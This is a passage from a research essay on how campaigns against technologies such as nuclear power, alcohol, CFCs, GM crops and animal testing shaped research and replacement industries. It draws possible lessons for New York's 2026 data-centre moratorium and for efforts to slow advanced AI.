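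Fossil fuels supplied part of the electricity that the unbuilt reactors would have generated. Qian found that countries with more nuclear capacity have fewer coal-fired plants, which implies that countries would have burned less coal if they had built more reactors. In the later version, Makarin and colleagues used satellite data to show that particle pollution in the nearest city fell by more than 15% after a nuclear plant opened. From this they calculated that the slowdown in nuclear construction since Chernobyl has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, mostly in democracies.

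They warn against taking that number literally, and the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size. The calculation assumes that the number of reactors would have kept growing at the earlier rate for 38 years, which gives 389 missing reactors, more than the 363 that were operating in 1985. The pollution estimate is also for a whole plant, while the 389 are individual reactors, and many plants have several.

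#### Opponents with fossil fuel interests

Some of the opposition to nuclear power came from its competitors. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies gave more to political campaigns after Chernobyl. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that did not exist before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions made more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl, while those sponsored by other unions did not.

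Companies may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power, so the American votes are weaker evidence than the British speeches. Even so, a campaign against one technology can gain allies who want a different replacement. The mining unions, for example, wanted Britain to burn coal and had no reason to care whether anyone built wind turbines.

### What replaced Germany's reactors

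Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's production from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then ran the model with and without the closures.

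Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from fossil fuels caused more deaths. This published estimate replaces the 2019 working paper's figure of about $12 billion. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the phase-out would seem worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

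Supporters of the phase-out point out that Germany burned less coal. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) note that nuclear and coal power both declined while electricity from wind, solar and biomass grew from 19 terawatt-hours in 2002 to 203 in 2018. The think tank Agora Energiewende (2021) likewise holds that wind power largely replaced nuclear power. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), from the campaign group WePlanet, instead attributes almost all of the replacement to fossil fuels.

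These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides make different comparisons. Take an invented country that always uses 100 terawatt-hours a year:

| | Nuclear | Coal | Renewables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the phase-out | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| After the phase-out | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No phase-out, same growth in renewables | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No phase-out, slower growth in renewables | 30 | 40 | 30 |

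Coal use fell from 50 to 40, as supporters of the phase-out say. But if the country would have built the same wind turbines and solar panels anyway, it could have cut coal use to 20 by keeping its reactors, so the phase-out left coal use twice as high as it could have been. If the country built the extra renewables only because the reactors were closing, the phase-out made no difference to coal use.

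Jarvis and colleagues take the growth of renewables as given, an assumption that critics reject. *Why Germany had to phase out nuclear to build its renewables* (Grist, 2011) argues that existing reactors would have reduced demand for new sources of power. *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (Energy Transition, 2019) makes a similar objection.

The assumption seems reasonable for the closures after Fukushima. Germany had set its renewable energy targets before the accident, and its feed-in laws applied whether or not reactors closed. The critics have a better case about the phase-out law of 2002. According to Ramana and Delumeau, the share of wind, solar and biomass rose by 2 percentage points in the decade before that law and by 14 in the decade after. But the stronger feed-in law of 2000 came into force at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell from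 these figures which law was responsible.

The United States had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Makarin and colleagues cite a study of a large nuclear plant that closed in 2012, after which gas plants in the same state made up the lost output and emissions rose. In the short run, replacement power usually comes from existing plants that can raise their output, which wind turbines cannot do when a reactor closes.

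### New York's moratorium on data centres

Opponents of AI data centres now use many of the methods that Americans used against reactors. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres by executive order. According to a law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the state's environmental department must stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The moratorium covers expansions as well as new buildings. Another state agency is studying the environmental effects of data centres. The moratorium ends when the new standards are ready, or after one year at the latest, according to Quartz (2026).

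The legislature had passed a broader bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. It would halt permits for data centres above 20 megawatts for a year and add permanent rules on electricity prices, water and labour. Hochul had not signed it by early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). Later that month she announced further rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting.

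The order affects plans much more than existing activity. New York has almost no large data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026), but by May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them to the state's grid (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). The order will probably stop much less than 12 gigawatts, because a request does not commit a developer to build. It may delay a $19.4 billion data centre in Genesee County. Hochul's staff told Axios that they expected the order to affect projects still waiting for certain environmental permits (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026).

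Other states have been more cautious. Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill in April. Arizona put a three-year pause on new sales tax breaks for data centres, which makes the centres more expensive but does not forbid them. Some towns and counties have adopted their own bans. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, which has not become law.

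### Local costs and concern about AI

Someone can oppose a data centre without objecting to AI. When Hochul signed the order, she said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, a depleted water supply or noise (King 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The environmental group Earthjustice also stressed electricity bills and pollution from fossil fuels when it urged her to act. It praised New Jersey, which had just passed three laws to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Sanders is a partial exception because he has also argued that a pause would give lawmakers time to deal with AI's effects on jobs and society.

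A quiet data centre that used little water and paid for its own solar power would meet most local objections, but it would not address the fear that AI systems will escape human control, because researchers could train the same systems in it.

The two groups can still help each other. At Bodega Bay, residents first opposed a nuclear plant because it would spoil the landscape, and only later because of the danger of an accident. People who join a campaign against a data centre because of their electricity bills might also come to worry about what its computers are used for. Piazza and Perretti expect their findings to apply to other disputes over where companies build, so a victory against one data centre could lead to more local protest. They are less confident that the findings apply to movements with broader aims, which would include the movement against advanced AI.

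### Where the computers stand

Blocking a data centre is less effective than blocking a reactor in one important way, because computing is easier to relocate than power generation. Electricity becomes more expensive to deliver over long distances, so a region that refuses a reactor needs another source of power nearby. But a company that cannot train an AI system in New York can train it in another state and still serve customers in New York. It can also move its chips to the new site, which is not possible with a half-built reactor.

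New York's order also stops projects when delay costs developers least. It applies to incomplete permit applications, so most of the affected developers have probably not paid for buildings or chips yet. They lose time and the money they spent on planning, but they can spend most of their money elsewhere. Even the Genesee County project would cost less than a tenth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent in the third quarter of 2026.

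For these reasons, the order is unlikely to have changed what AI researchers work on. It is more likely to change where companies build and how they power their computers. The legislature's bill would go further, requiring large data centres to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact existing facilities*). That could redirect investment in energy, but not research in AI.

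Restrictions would affect AI research if they made computing scarce nationwide. Companies would then have to choose whether to use their computers to serve customers or to develop new systems. A national moratorium would be much more likely to have this effect than scattered local ones, although companies could still build abroad.

A shortage of computing would not necessarily move researchers into safety work. Hicks's argument implies that expensive computing would give companies a stronger reason to study how to train and run AI systems with fewer chips. That is capabilities research, and its results would remain useful after the moratorium ended.

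## Campaigns that helped create the replacement

Opponents who block a reactor or a data centre usually leave others to decide what to use instead. Some campaigns also promote a particular replacement, or push a company into paying for one. The best-known American cases concern soft drinks, wind power and substitutes for animal tests.

### Opposing an industry and promoting a product

In *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements*, Hess (2005) describes campaigns that promote an alternative technology or product and policies that favour it. Advocacy groups in these campaigns usually work with private firms that make or sell the alternative. Campaigns against an industry, which Hess calls industrial opposition movements, rely more on protest.

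An opposition campaign can succeed as soon as a company cancels a project, but a campaign for a product depends on business from the start because somebody has to design, sell and maintain the product. A campaign for a product can grow out of an opposition campaign when opponents have to say what they would use instead. The Danish renewable energy group OVE grew out of the antinuclear campaign OOA in this way. Opponents can also create customers for entrepreneurs who never joined the campaign.

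When campaigners work with firms, the product tends to change. Hess studied nutritional therapies, wind energy and open-source software, and found that large companies in established industries tended to take over the alternatives and redesign them to fit existing products and systems. Campaigners and companies then argued about the design. In Denmark, neighbours often bought a turbine together, while in the United States General Electric and Goldman Sachs became major investors in wind power. People who wanted villages to own their electricity supply had less reason to welcome those investments than people who wanted less pollution.

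### Temperance and soft drinks

In the late nineteenth century the Woman's Christian Temperance Union was the leading American organisation against alcohol. It campaigned for laws against drinking and for school lessons about the harm alcohol does.

*From Pabst to Pepsi* (Hiatt, Sine and Tolbert, 2009) related the tactics of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union to the failure of breweries and the founding of soft drink producers. It concluded that the union contributed to brewery failures by making drinking less respectable and promoting temperance laws. The same changes helped people start soft drink businesses, because customers wanted something else to drink and entrepreneurs had a good argument for selling it. *Gone with the Wind* (Carlos, Sine and colleagues, 2018) describes these opportunities as an unexpected result of the campaign against brewing.

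Coca-Cola is the most famous example. According to EBSCO's *Pemberton Introduces Coca-Cola*, the Atlanta pharmacist John Pemberton created it as a temperance drink in response to local bans on alcohol. He mixed carbonated water with a flavoured syrup and sold it at drugstore soda fountains, where people already met. He introduced it in 1886, 34 years before national Prohibition, in the small market that local bans had opened, and it made a modest profit at first. Nobody had to pay for a research programme because the ingredients and the soda fountains already existed.

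The soft drink industry would probably have grown without the union, though perhaps more slowly. The American population nearly doubled in this period, and more people moved to cities. Pemberton sold Coca-Cola as a remedy for headaches and depression, which had little to do with temperance. The union may also have been strongest in places where people already drank less beer. If so, the study's estimate of the union's effect would include some of the effect of local habits.

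The replacement was also only partial. A soft drink can replace beer as refreshment or as a reason to sit with friends, but it does not make anyone drunk. Brewers returned after Prohibition ended in 1933. The substitute also had harms, since sugary drinks raise the risk of type 2 diabetes.

### Environmental groups and American wind power

The oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1978 raised fuel prices, and the price of electricity for American households nearly doubled. Environmental groups used the crisis to argue for renewable energy. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which required utilities to connect independent power plants to the grid and buy their electricity. Hundreds of entrepreneurs then applied to build wind power facilities. In 1990 Germany's Feed-in Law also required utilities to connect small producers and buy their electricity.

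Sine and Lee (2009), in *Tilting at windmills*, studied these early ventures between 1978 and 1992 and found more attempts to start wind businesses where environmental organisations had more members. The direct and indirect effects of these groups were larger than the effect of land with good wind. Part of their influence came through state policy, as members pressed for favourable rules that attracted entrepreneurs. Membership also strengthened the effects of good wind, market conditions and skilled workers.

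Members mattered more than wind. A windy state was of little use to an entrepreneur if its regulators did not understand the business or its rules favoured the utility. However, the result concerns attempts to start a business, many of which never produced a working wind farm.

Vasi (2009), in *Social Movements and Industry Development*, compared countries and regions within them. Wind power grew fastest in places that had a high density of environmental groups and either good wind or favourable political conditions. This is consistent with Sine and Lee's finding that the groups made other advantages more useful, and it suggests that activists could achieve little in a region with little wind and a hostile government.

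#### When the industry no longer needs the movement

The early wind industry still depended heavily on government money. Congress cancelled the federal tax credits for wind power in 1986, when oil was cheap again, and the market collapsed. Congress introduced new credits in 1992. Carlos and colleagues counted the wind farms founded in each state from 1992 to 2007, when American wind capacity rose from 1,680 to about 18,000 megawatts. They measured the movement's strength by Sierra Club membership.

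States with more members gained more new wind farms. The link was weaker where many wind farms already existed and where the state required electricity sellers to get a set share from renewable sources. By the reported estimates, such a law multiplied the number of new wind farms by about 2.6, other things being equal. It also made windy land matter more, since investors looking for a profit depend more on the law and a good site than on local enthusiasm.

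Education may help a young industry more than confrontation does. Acadia Center's *How social movements catalyse entrepreneurship in emerging industries such as green energy*, a summary of research on American solar power, describes groups that ran training programmes, corrected false claims and pushed for better regulation. These groups made new solar companies seem more credible and helped them find customers. Acadia Center was one of the groups in the research, so its summary is hardly neutral.

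Wind power also met opposition as it expanded. Carlos and colleagues found newspaper reports of 1,618 protests against wind projects. Massachusetts had 186 in 2003 alone, almost all against an offshore wind farm in Nantucket Sound. Each additional protest in a state was associated with about 7% fewer new wind farms there two years later. The effect on a particular site may be larger, because developers could move elsewhere in the same state. For example, when opponents stopped a project in Springwater, New York, the developer turned to other parts of the state.

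#### Did opposition to nuclear power matter here?

None of these studies measures opposition to nuclear power. The Sierra Club had even supported the reactors at Diablo Canyon. States with many members probably also have officials and voters who like wind power for other reasons, so the estimates may overstate the organisations' effect. In the later study, membership and the number of existing wind farms were so closely correlated (0.84) that a statistical adjustment was needed to separate their effects.

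The studies also count businesses rather than research. More wind farms mean a larger market, which should encourage inventors, but some of those inventors were in Denmark rather than the United States. The American evidence supports the claim that an environmental movement can help a replacement find its first customers. It provides much less information about whether those customers would otherwise have bought nuclear power.

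### Henry Spira and the Draize test

The campaign against animal tests in cosmetics is the clearest case of opponents persuading companies to pay for research on a replacement. Since the 1940s, companies had used the Draize test to check whether a substance might damage human eyes. According to the philosopher Peter Singer, technicians held conscious rabbits in stocks, put the substance in one eye of each rabbit and graded the damage over several days.

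On 15 April 1980 the New York activist Henry Spira took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. Its headline was "How Many Rabbits Does Revlon Blind for Beauty's Sake?", according to Scientific American's *Beauty and the Beasts*. The cosmetics company Revlon agreed to give Rockefeller University $750,000 over three years for research on an alternative. Its competitor Avon pledged the same amount in 1981, according to the catalogue of Spira's papers at WellBeing International. Spira also negotiated the industry's first funding for the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing at Johns Hopkins University, according to The New York Times' *Henry Spira, 71, Animal Rights Crusader*.

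The sums were small for such large companies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Household products and laboratory animal testing*, from the mid-1980s, reports that the cosmetics industry had given about $5 million, including $2 million to Johns Hopkins. An activist from People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals called this a token and put it at 25 cents for every $30,000 of sales. The director of the Rockefeller programme had asked government agencies and other companies for more money and received "interest, but no funding". After five years, the programme had no proven replacement for the Draize test.

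It did produce a useful method. WellBeing News credits the programme with the neutral red test, in which a technician exposes cells in a dish to a substance and then adds a red dye. Living cells absorb the dye, so the amount absorbed shows how many survived. The international guideline based on this method, number 432, covers substances that become toxic in light, a different danger from the one the Draize test measures. The OECD did not approve eye tests without live animals until 2009. These tests used eyes from slaughtered cattle and chickens, and at first could identify only severe irritants.

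#### Laws on cosmetics and medicines

The European Union went further than the companies had, banning animal tests on finished cosmetics in 2004 and on their ingredients in 2009. Since March 2013 it has also banned the sale of new cosmetics tested on animals elsewhere to meet the cosmetics rules. The deadlines gave companies a reason to fund new methods, but the last one arrived before some tests, such as those for harm to reproduction, had a full replacement. European chemicals law can still require animal tests on some of the same ingredients.

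The change took much longer for medicines. A 2022 American law recognised animal-free methods as a possible way to show that a drug is safe enough to try in people. On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026), the agency that approves American medicines, replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. It also published 25 examples of new methods in use. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the evidence that companies must provide. Experts cited in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* say that an earlier FDA plan has had some effect in its first year, but they expect difficulty using the methods on a larger scale and getting other countries to accept them.

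Research funding has also begun to shift. Rise for Animals' *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, announced more than $88 million for infrastructure and a challenge worth over $7 million to improve measurements in laboratory methods. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Physicians Committee Applauds New Guidance on Animal Use From Two NIH Institutes* reports that two of the agency's institutes now ask applicants to include a justification for any animal use in the public summary of their proposals.

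In November 2025, the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in research. Campaigners want a legal timetable. Animal Free Research UK's *Supporting Herbie's Law* (2025) proposes phasing out animal testing over ten years and helping scientists make the change.

These policies came more than 40 years after Spira's advertisement. By then researchers could grow small models of human organs and use computers to simulate the effects of chemicals, and many scientists had come to doubt that results in animals predict results in humans. Campaigners kept raising the subject with politicians, but it is unknown how much of the recent funding resulted from their work.

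### How many tests have companies actually replaced?

Nobody has a good count of how many animal tests were replaced by other methods. Many cosmetics companies gave up the Draize test, as Scientific American reports, but a company can do that without a replacement if it uses ingredients already known to be safe. In the 1980s, an industry poll found that companies had reduced the number of animals in toxicity tests by 75% to 90% within a few years. Much of this reduction came from changing the tests rather than replacing them. For decades, companies had used the LD50 test, in which technicians gave increasing doses to as many as 200 mice or rats until half of them died. Many switched to a test that needed far fewer animals. Procter & Gamble continued to test on rabbits' eyes but diluted the substances to a tenth of their earlier strength.

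National figures combine product tests with medical research and leave out most of the animals. American laboratories reported using 2,074,000 animals in 1984, not counting mice and rats. For 2025, Rise for Animals' *First Look* (2026) found over 1.9 million at 995 facilities, more than a million of them fish. Without the fish, the total is less than half the 1984 figure. But scientists use mice and rats far more than any other animals, so a laboratory that switched from rabbits to mice would appear to have stopped using animals. Estimates of the full American total in the 1980s ranged from 17 million to 70 million a year.

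Britain counts mice and rats too, and its total remains large. ForceChange's petition *Stop The Cruelty* (2026) puts it at 2.54 million in 2025, and Briggs (2026), in *More than one million animal experiments in Scotland since 2021*, reports over a million experiments in Scotland alone in about five years. These totals can't show how many experiments new methods have replaced, because the amount of research also changes. If research doubles and new methods replace half of the animal experiments, the number of animals stays the same.

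New methods can create new uses for animals. Clusters of human brain cells are among the most promising replacements for animals in brain research. Rise for Animals describes a 2026 experiment at Stanford University in which researchers put such clusters into mice bred to lack most of their own cortex. The NIH has asked institutions whether they could report every year how many animals they use. Without that count, it will be impossible to tell whether the new money reduces the number.

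### What the successes have in common

In each case, somebody could sell or use the replacement before it was good enough for everyone. Soda fountains needed only a few customers in towns without saloons. Wind companies could start in states with favourable rules. American cosmetics makers had to show that they had tested a product for safety or print a warning on it, but the law did not require animal tests. They could therefore adopt a cell test for one type of ingredient and keep the old test for the rest. Drug companies had much less freedom, which helps explain why the testing of medicines changed much later.

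The first buyers also had a reason to accept an imperfect replacement. Some drinkers wanted to avoid alcohol, and some cosmetics customers wanted to avoid cruelty. Utilities were reluctant to buy wind power, but the 1978 law required them to. Tax credits then made the business attractive to investors who may not have cared about the environment.

Wealthy companies targeted by a campaign much less often pay for research into alternatives. Revlon and Avon did, but brewers did not invent Coca-Cola in response to the temperance movement, and American utilities did not found the wind industry. The difference is probably what campaigners asked the companies to give up. Revlon could stop testing on rabbits' eyes and keep selling the same cosmetics, whereas a brewery that promoted soft drinks would have helped to replace its own product. AI companies can afford to fund alternatives, but if capabilities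 research keeps their products competitive, their position is closer to the brewery's than to Revlon's.

A company may be unable to stop animal testing even if it wants to. In the 1980s, cosmetics executives told John McArdle of the US Humane Society that they would like to stop animal tests but feared losing their insurance. McArdle thought lawyers and insurers still regarded animal tests as the standard a company had to meet. A new method therefore had to work in the laboratory and also be accepted by people outside the company.

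### Campaigns that produced no replacement

Researchers tend to choose these cases because a new industry or method appeared. This is selection bias, and it makes the common features of successful campaigns look more important than they may be. Suppose there have been 100 campaigns, and 10 of them led to a replacement. In 8 of those 10, a small market already existed. A historian who studies only the successes might conclude that a small market is the key. With these invented figures, two very different histories would produce the same 8 out of 10:

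| | Campaigns | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First history:** small market existed | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| No small market | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| **Second history:** small market existed | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| No small market | 20 | 2 | 10% |

In the first history, campaigns with a small market succeed six times as often as those without one. In the second, having a small market makes no difference, and most successful campaigns have one only because most campaigns do. Telling the two histories apart requires data on failed campaigns as well as successful ones.

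The wind power studies partly avoid the problem, because they include states where nobody built anything. In Carlos and colleagues' data, almost 80% of the yearly figures for individual states are zero. But the studies look at variation within an industry that succeeded, so they cannot show how often a movement promotes a technology that never finds a market anywhere.

Japan's antinuclear movement blocked many reactors but failed to shift the country toward renewable energy. Decades later, wind and solar power still supplied very little of its electricity.

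The animal movement offers a closer comparison, since many of the same people opposed product tests and medical experiments at the same time. In the 1980s, McArdle rated progress toward alternatives on a scale of 1 to 10, giving product testing about 5 and research "barely" 1. Product tests are meant to settle narrow questions, such as whether a shampoo will hurt the eyes, and scientists can sometimes do that with a dish of cells. Studying how a disease spreads through the body often requires a whole body, and a small group of customers could not create demand for a substitute that scientists did not know how to make. Spira had shown that a campaign could get companies to pay for a search for alternatives, but whether such a search succeeds depends a good deal on the problem.

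## Bans, treaties and lawsuits

A law can raise the cost of a technology for every producer in a country, and a treaty can do so in many countries at once. The clearest evidence that such measures change research comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, stable gases. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators in 1928 and later in air conditioners, foams, spray cans and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

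In 1987 high-income countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and added other chemicals. Production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade.

### Research after the Montreal Protocol

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) showed that the treaty increased research on alternatives to CFCs. The working paper (Dugoua, 2023) describes the method. Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the molecules' names. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one.

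She drew her comparison group from hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have many industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 whose counts had moved most like those of the CFC substitutes before 1987.

| | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Additional number per year after it | 21 | 13 |
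| Increase by difference-in-differences | almost 400% | over 500% |
| Increase by synthetic control | 135% | 180% |

The synthetic control method treats all 14 substitutes as a single group. It compares them with an artificial molecule, a weighted average of other chemicals, with weights chosen so that its history before the treaty matches the group's. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the treaty. If about 100 patents would have appeared without the treaty, the first method implies that nearly 500 appeared with it, and synthetic control implies 235.

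The lower figures seem more reliable. Almost 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, and the first method counts each of these patents more than once. It also uses a comparison group chosen because it had moved in parallel with the substitutes, so the parallel movement is not an independent check. Dugoua did check the synthetic control independently by fitting it to only the earliest years, and it predicted the remaining years before the treaty well.

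The 135% increase in patents is in line with what other research would predict. According to a 1983 estimate, merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Dividing the increase in patents by that price increase gives 0.14% to 0.27% more patents for each 1% rise in price. Popp's study of energy prices found 0.06% in the short run and 0.35% in the long run.

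Companies filed more than 96% of the patents, and Dugoua knows of no government programme that paid specifically for research on the substitutes. The treaty therefore worked like a tax on CFCs rather than a subsidy for their substitutes. It succeeded without a subsidy partly because the most promising replacements for CFCs in cooling were close chemical relatives, which the same companies could make. The study does not show where the researchers came from, so some may have moved from work on CFCs and others from unrelated work.

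### Spray cans and worried consumers

The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries banned CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, and some companies voluntarily stopped using the chemicals to protect their image. Research on the 14 substitutes did not increase. Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, which required little research.

This comparison is limited because the 14 molecules were meant for foams, refrigeration and solvents, so the data would not show a burst of research on pump sprays. But it suggests that a ban on the easiest use gave companies little reason to work on the harder ones.

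Some manufacturers had begun to look for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, when wider regulation seemed possible. They stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much, and a new American administration strongly opposed regulation. Without a law, customers had no reason to pay the higher price.

Pressure from consumers is unlikely to be the main explanation for the later increase in research. It could have played a part, since scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985 and attributed it to CFCs in March 1988. But Dugoua looked separately at substitutes that went into consumer products and those that did not, and found that patents on those that did not rose about as much as patents overall.

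There is little sign of a mass campaign at the time of the treaty, although voters could still have influenced it. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an opinion article, cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The negotiations also depended on luck. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration and approved the treaty. Britain, the main opponent of controls, gave up the European Community's presidency at the right moment, and governments that favoured controls took over the talks. The Montreal Protocol is therefore much better evidence that treaties can work than that campaigns can.

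### Why countries did not stay outside

When some countries restrict a product, others can profit by continuing to make it. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by restricting trade with countries that did not join, both in CFCs and in products containing them. Members also threatened to restrict trade in products made using CFCs but not containing them.

Suppose a country exports $100 million of refrigerators a year and earns a profit of 10%. Giving up CFCs would cost its manufacturers $5 million a year. (The figures are invented.)

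| Share of exports bought by treaty members | Profit lost by staying outside | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $5 million | Stay outside |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | Either |
| 80% | $8 million | $5 million | Join |

Each country that joins makes it more expensive for the rest to stay outside. The restrictions also protected companies that invested in substitutes, because a competitor could not move to a non-member country and sell cheaper refrigerators containing CFCs back to member countries.

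The size of this effect on research is unknown. All the high-income countries ratified the treaty between April and December 1988, so they can't be compared with a similar group that faced the production limits but not the trade restrictions.

### Did the substitutes already exist?

Sceptics argue that governments agreed to the treaty because the chemical industry already had replacements. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Around the time of the signing, DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives, and an executive spoke of a billion-pound market.

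Patents rose gradually for several years after the treaty created a market. If companies had been holding back finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them right away, and the numbers would then have dropped. Keeping inventions secret would also have been risky, because several competitors were working on the same chemicals and any of them could have patented first.

Chemists knew that a good replacement had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. For example, CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Inventors had patented compounds of this kind in the 1930s, and companies were already making HCFC-22 on a large scale. But for most uses, companies still had to find out whether the substitutes were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to redesign equipment to use them.

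So in 1987 the industry had good candidates for CFC substitutes but few finished products. The candidates probably made governments more willing to sign the treaty, and the treaty made it worthwhile for companies to finish the work. The first target was modest enough that companies could meet part of it by recycling CFCs and wasting less. As research made the substitutes cheaper, governments could agree on the stricter targets of 1990 and 1992.

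Some of the replacements were harmful too. HCFCs still damage ozone, though less than CFCs, and HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments later extended the treaty to phase out HCFCs and, in 2016, to reduce HFCs.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops won restrictions only in Europe. Several governments blocked approvals from the late 1990s, and the European Union authorised no new GM crops until 2004. Campaigners also persuaded many supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

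These restrictions affected research through field trials. A company has to grow a new variety outdoors for several seasons before it can sell it, and each trial in Europe needed official permission. Activists destroyed some of the plots. In 2003 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reviewed GM research in Europe and found that applications for field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998. About two fifths of the organisations that answered its survey had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years, including about three fifths of the companies.

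Some companies moved the research instead of ending it. In 2004 the Swiss company Syngenta decided to move GM crop research from Britain to North Carolina. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the same state in 2012 and stopped developing GM crops intended only for the European market. Farmers outside Europe kept planting more GM crops, and the worldwide area grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to over 180 million in 2016. Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

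The restrictions on GM crops clearly reduced research in Europe, but some of it would probably have moved anyway, because American farmers were better customers. It is unclear how much of the money from cancelled projects went to conventional plant breeding or organic farming, which many opponents of GM crops preferred. A company that had invested in GM seeds could earn more by selling them in America than by switching to a technology that European campaigners favoured.

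Trade again influenced which GM crops farmers grew. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat after North American farmers worried that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse to buy their crop. The farmers needed the export market, even though European law didn't apply to their fields. GM soya continued to spread because European livestock farmers kept buying it.

#### Protest inside German drug companies

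Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L. G. Thomas studied how such opposition influences decisions within a company. Their 2009 article *From Streets to Suites* compares six German drug firms during the campaign against genetic engineering in the 1980s. Protest made it uncertain whether investing in biotechnology would pay off, which weakened the position of managers and scientists who wanted their company to adopt it. The effect depended on each firm's internal politics and was smaller where biotechnology had powerful supporters.

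The uncertainty could last more than a decade. In 1984 the drug company Hoechst applied to build a plant near Frankfurt that would use genetically modified bacteria to make human insulin. Production began in 1998, after years of political opposition and court cases. But protest does not explain all the German investment in American biotechnology. In 1981, before the German campaign had become strong, Hoechst agreed to give Massachusetts General Hospital about $70 million for research because American scientists were ahead.

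Six firms are too few to show how large the effect was, but comparing them helps explain why the same protest can stop a project at one company and only delay it at another. Opposition to genetically engineered medicines later faded in Europe while opposition to GM crops continued, probably because patients could see the benefit of insulin but shoppers gained little from GM soya.

### When liability redirects research

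A lawsuit can also make a technology more expensive, because companies that may have to pay for harm have a reason to spend money preventing it. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $50 million safety programme would reduce the chance to 2%. If the company is liable, the programme cuts its expected damages from $100 million to $20 million, so spending $50 million saves it $80 million. If the company is not liable, it doesn't have this reason to fund the programme.

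But if nobody knows how to reduce the risk at a reasonable cost, the company can avoid the expected $100 million only by withdrawing the product, so liability reduces research without redirecting it.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found examples of both outcomes in medicine. Their 2021 article *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* covers radiation devices such as CT scanners. In late 2009 the American press reported that hospitals had given some patients far too much radiation during scans. Companies then filed more patents on reducing radiation and released more new devices, compared with other kinds of medical equipment. Hospitals still needed scanners, so a manufacturer could profit by offering a safer one. The study measures the effect of alarm about the accidents, including patients' worries as well as the fear of lawsuits.

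*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes a worse outcome for medical implants. Jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, failed in many patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth. Facing enormous legal costs for a tiny market, DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents on implants fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices, while patents on the materials did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers.

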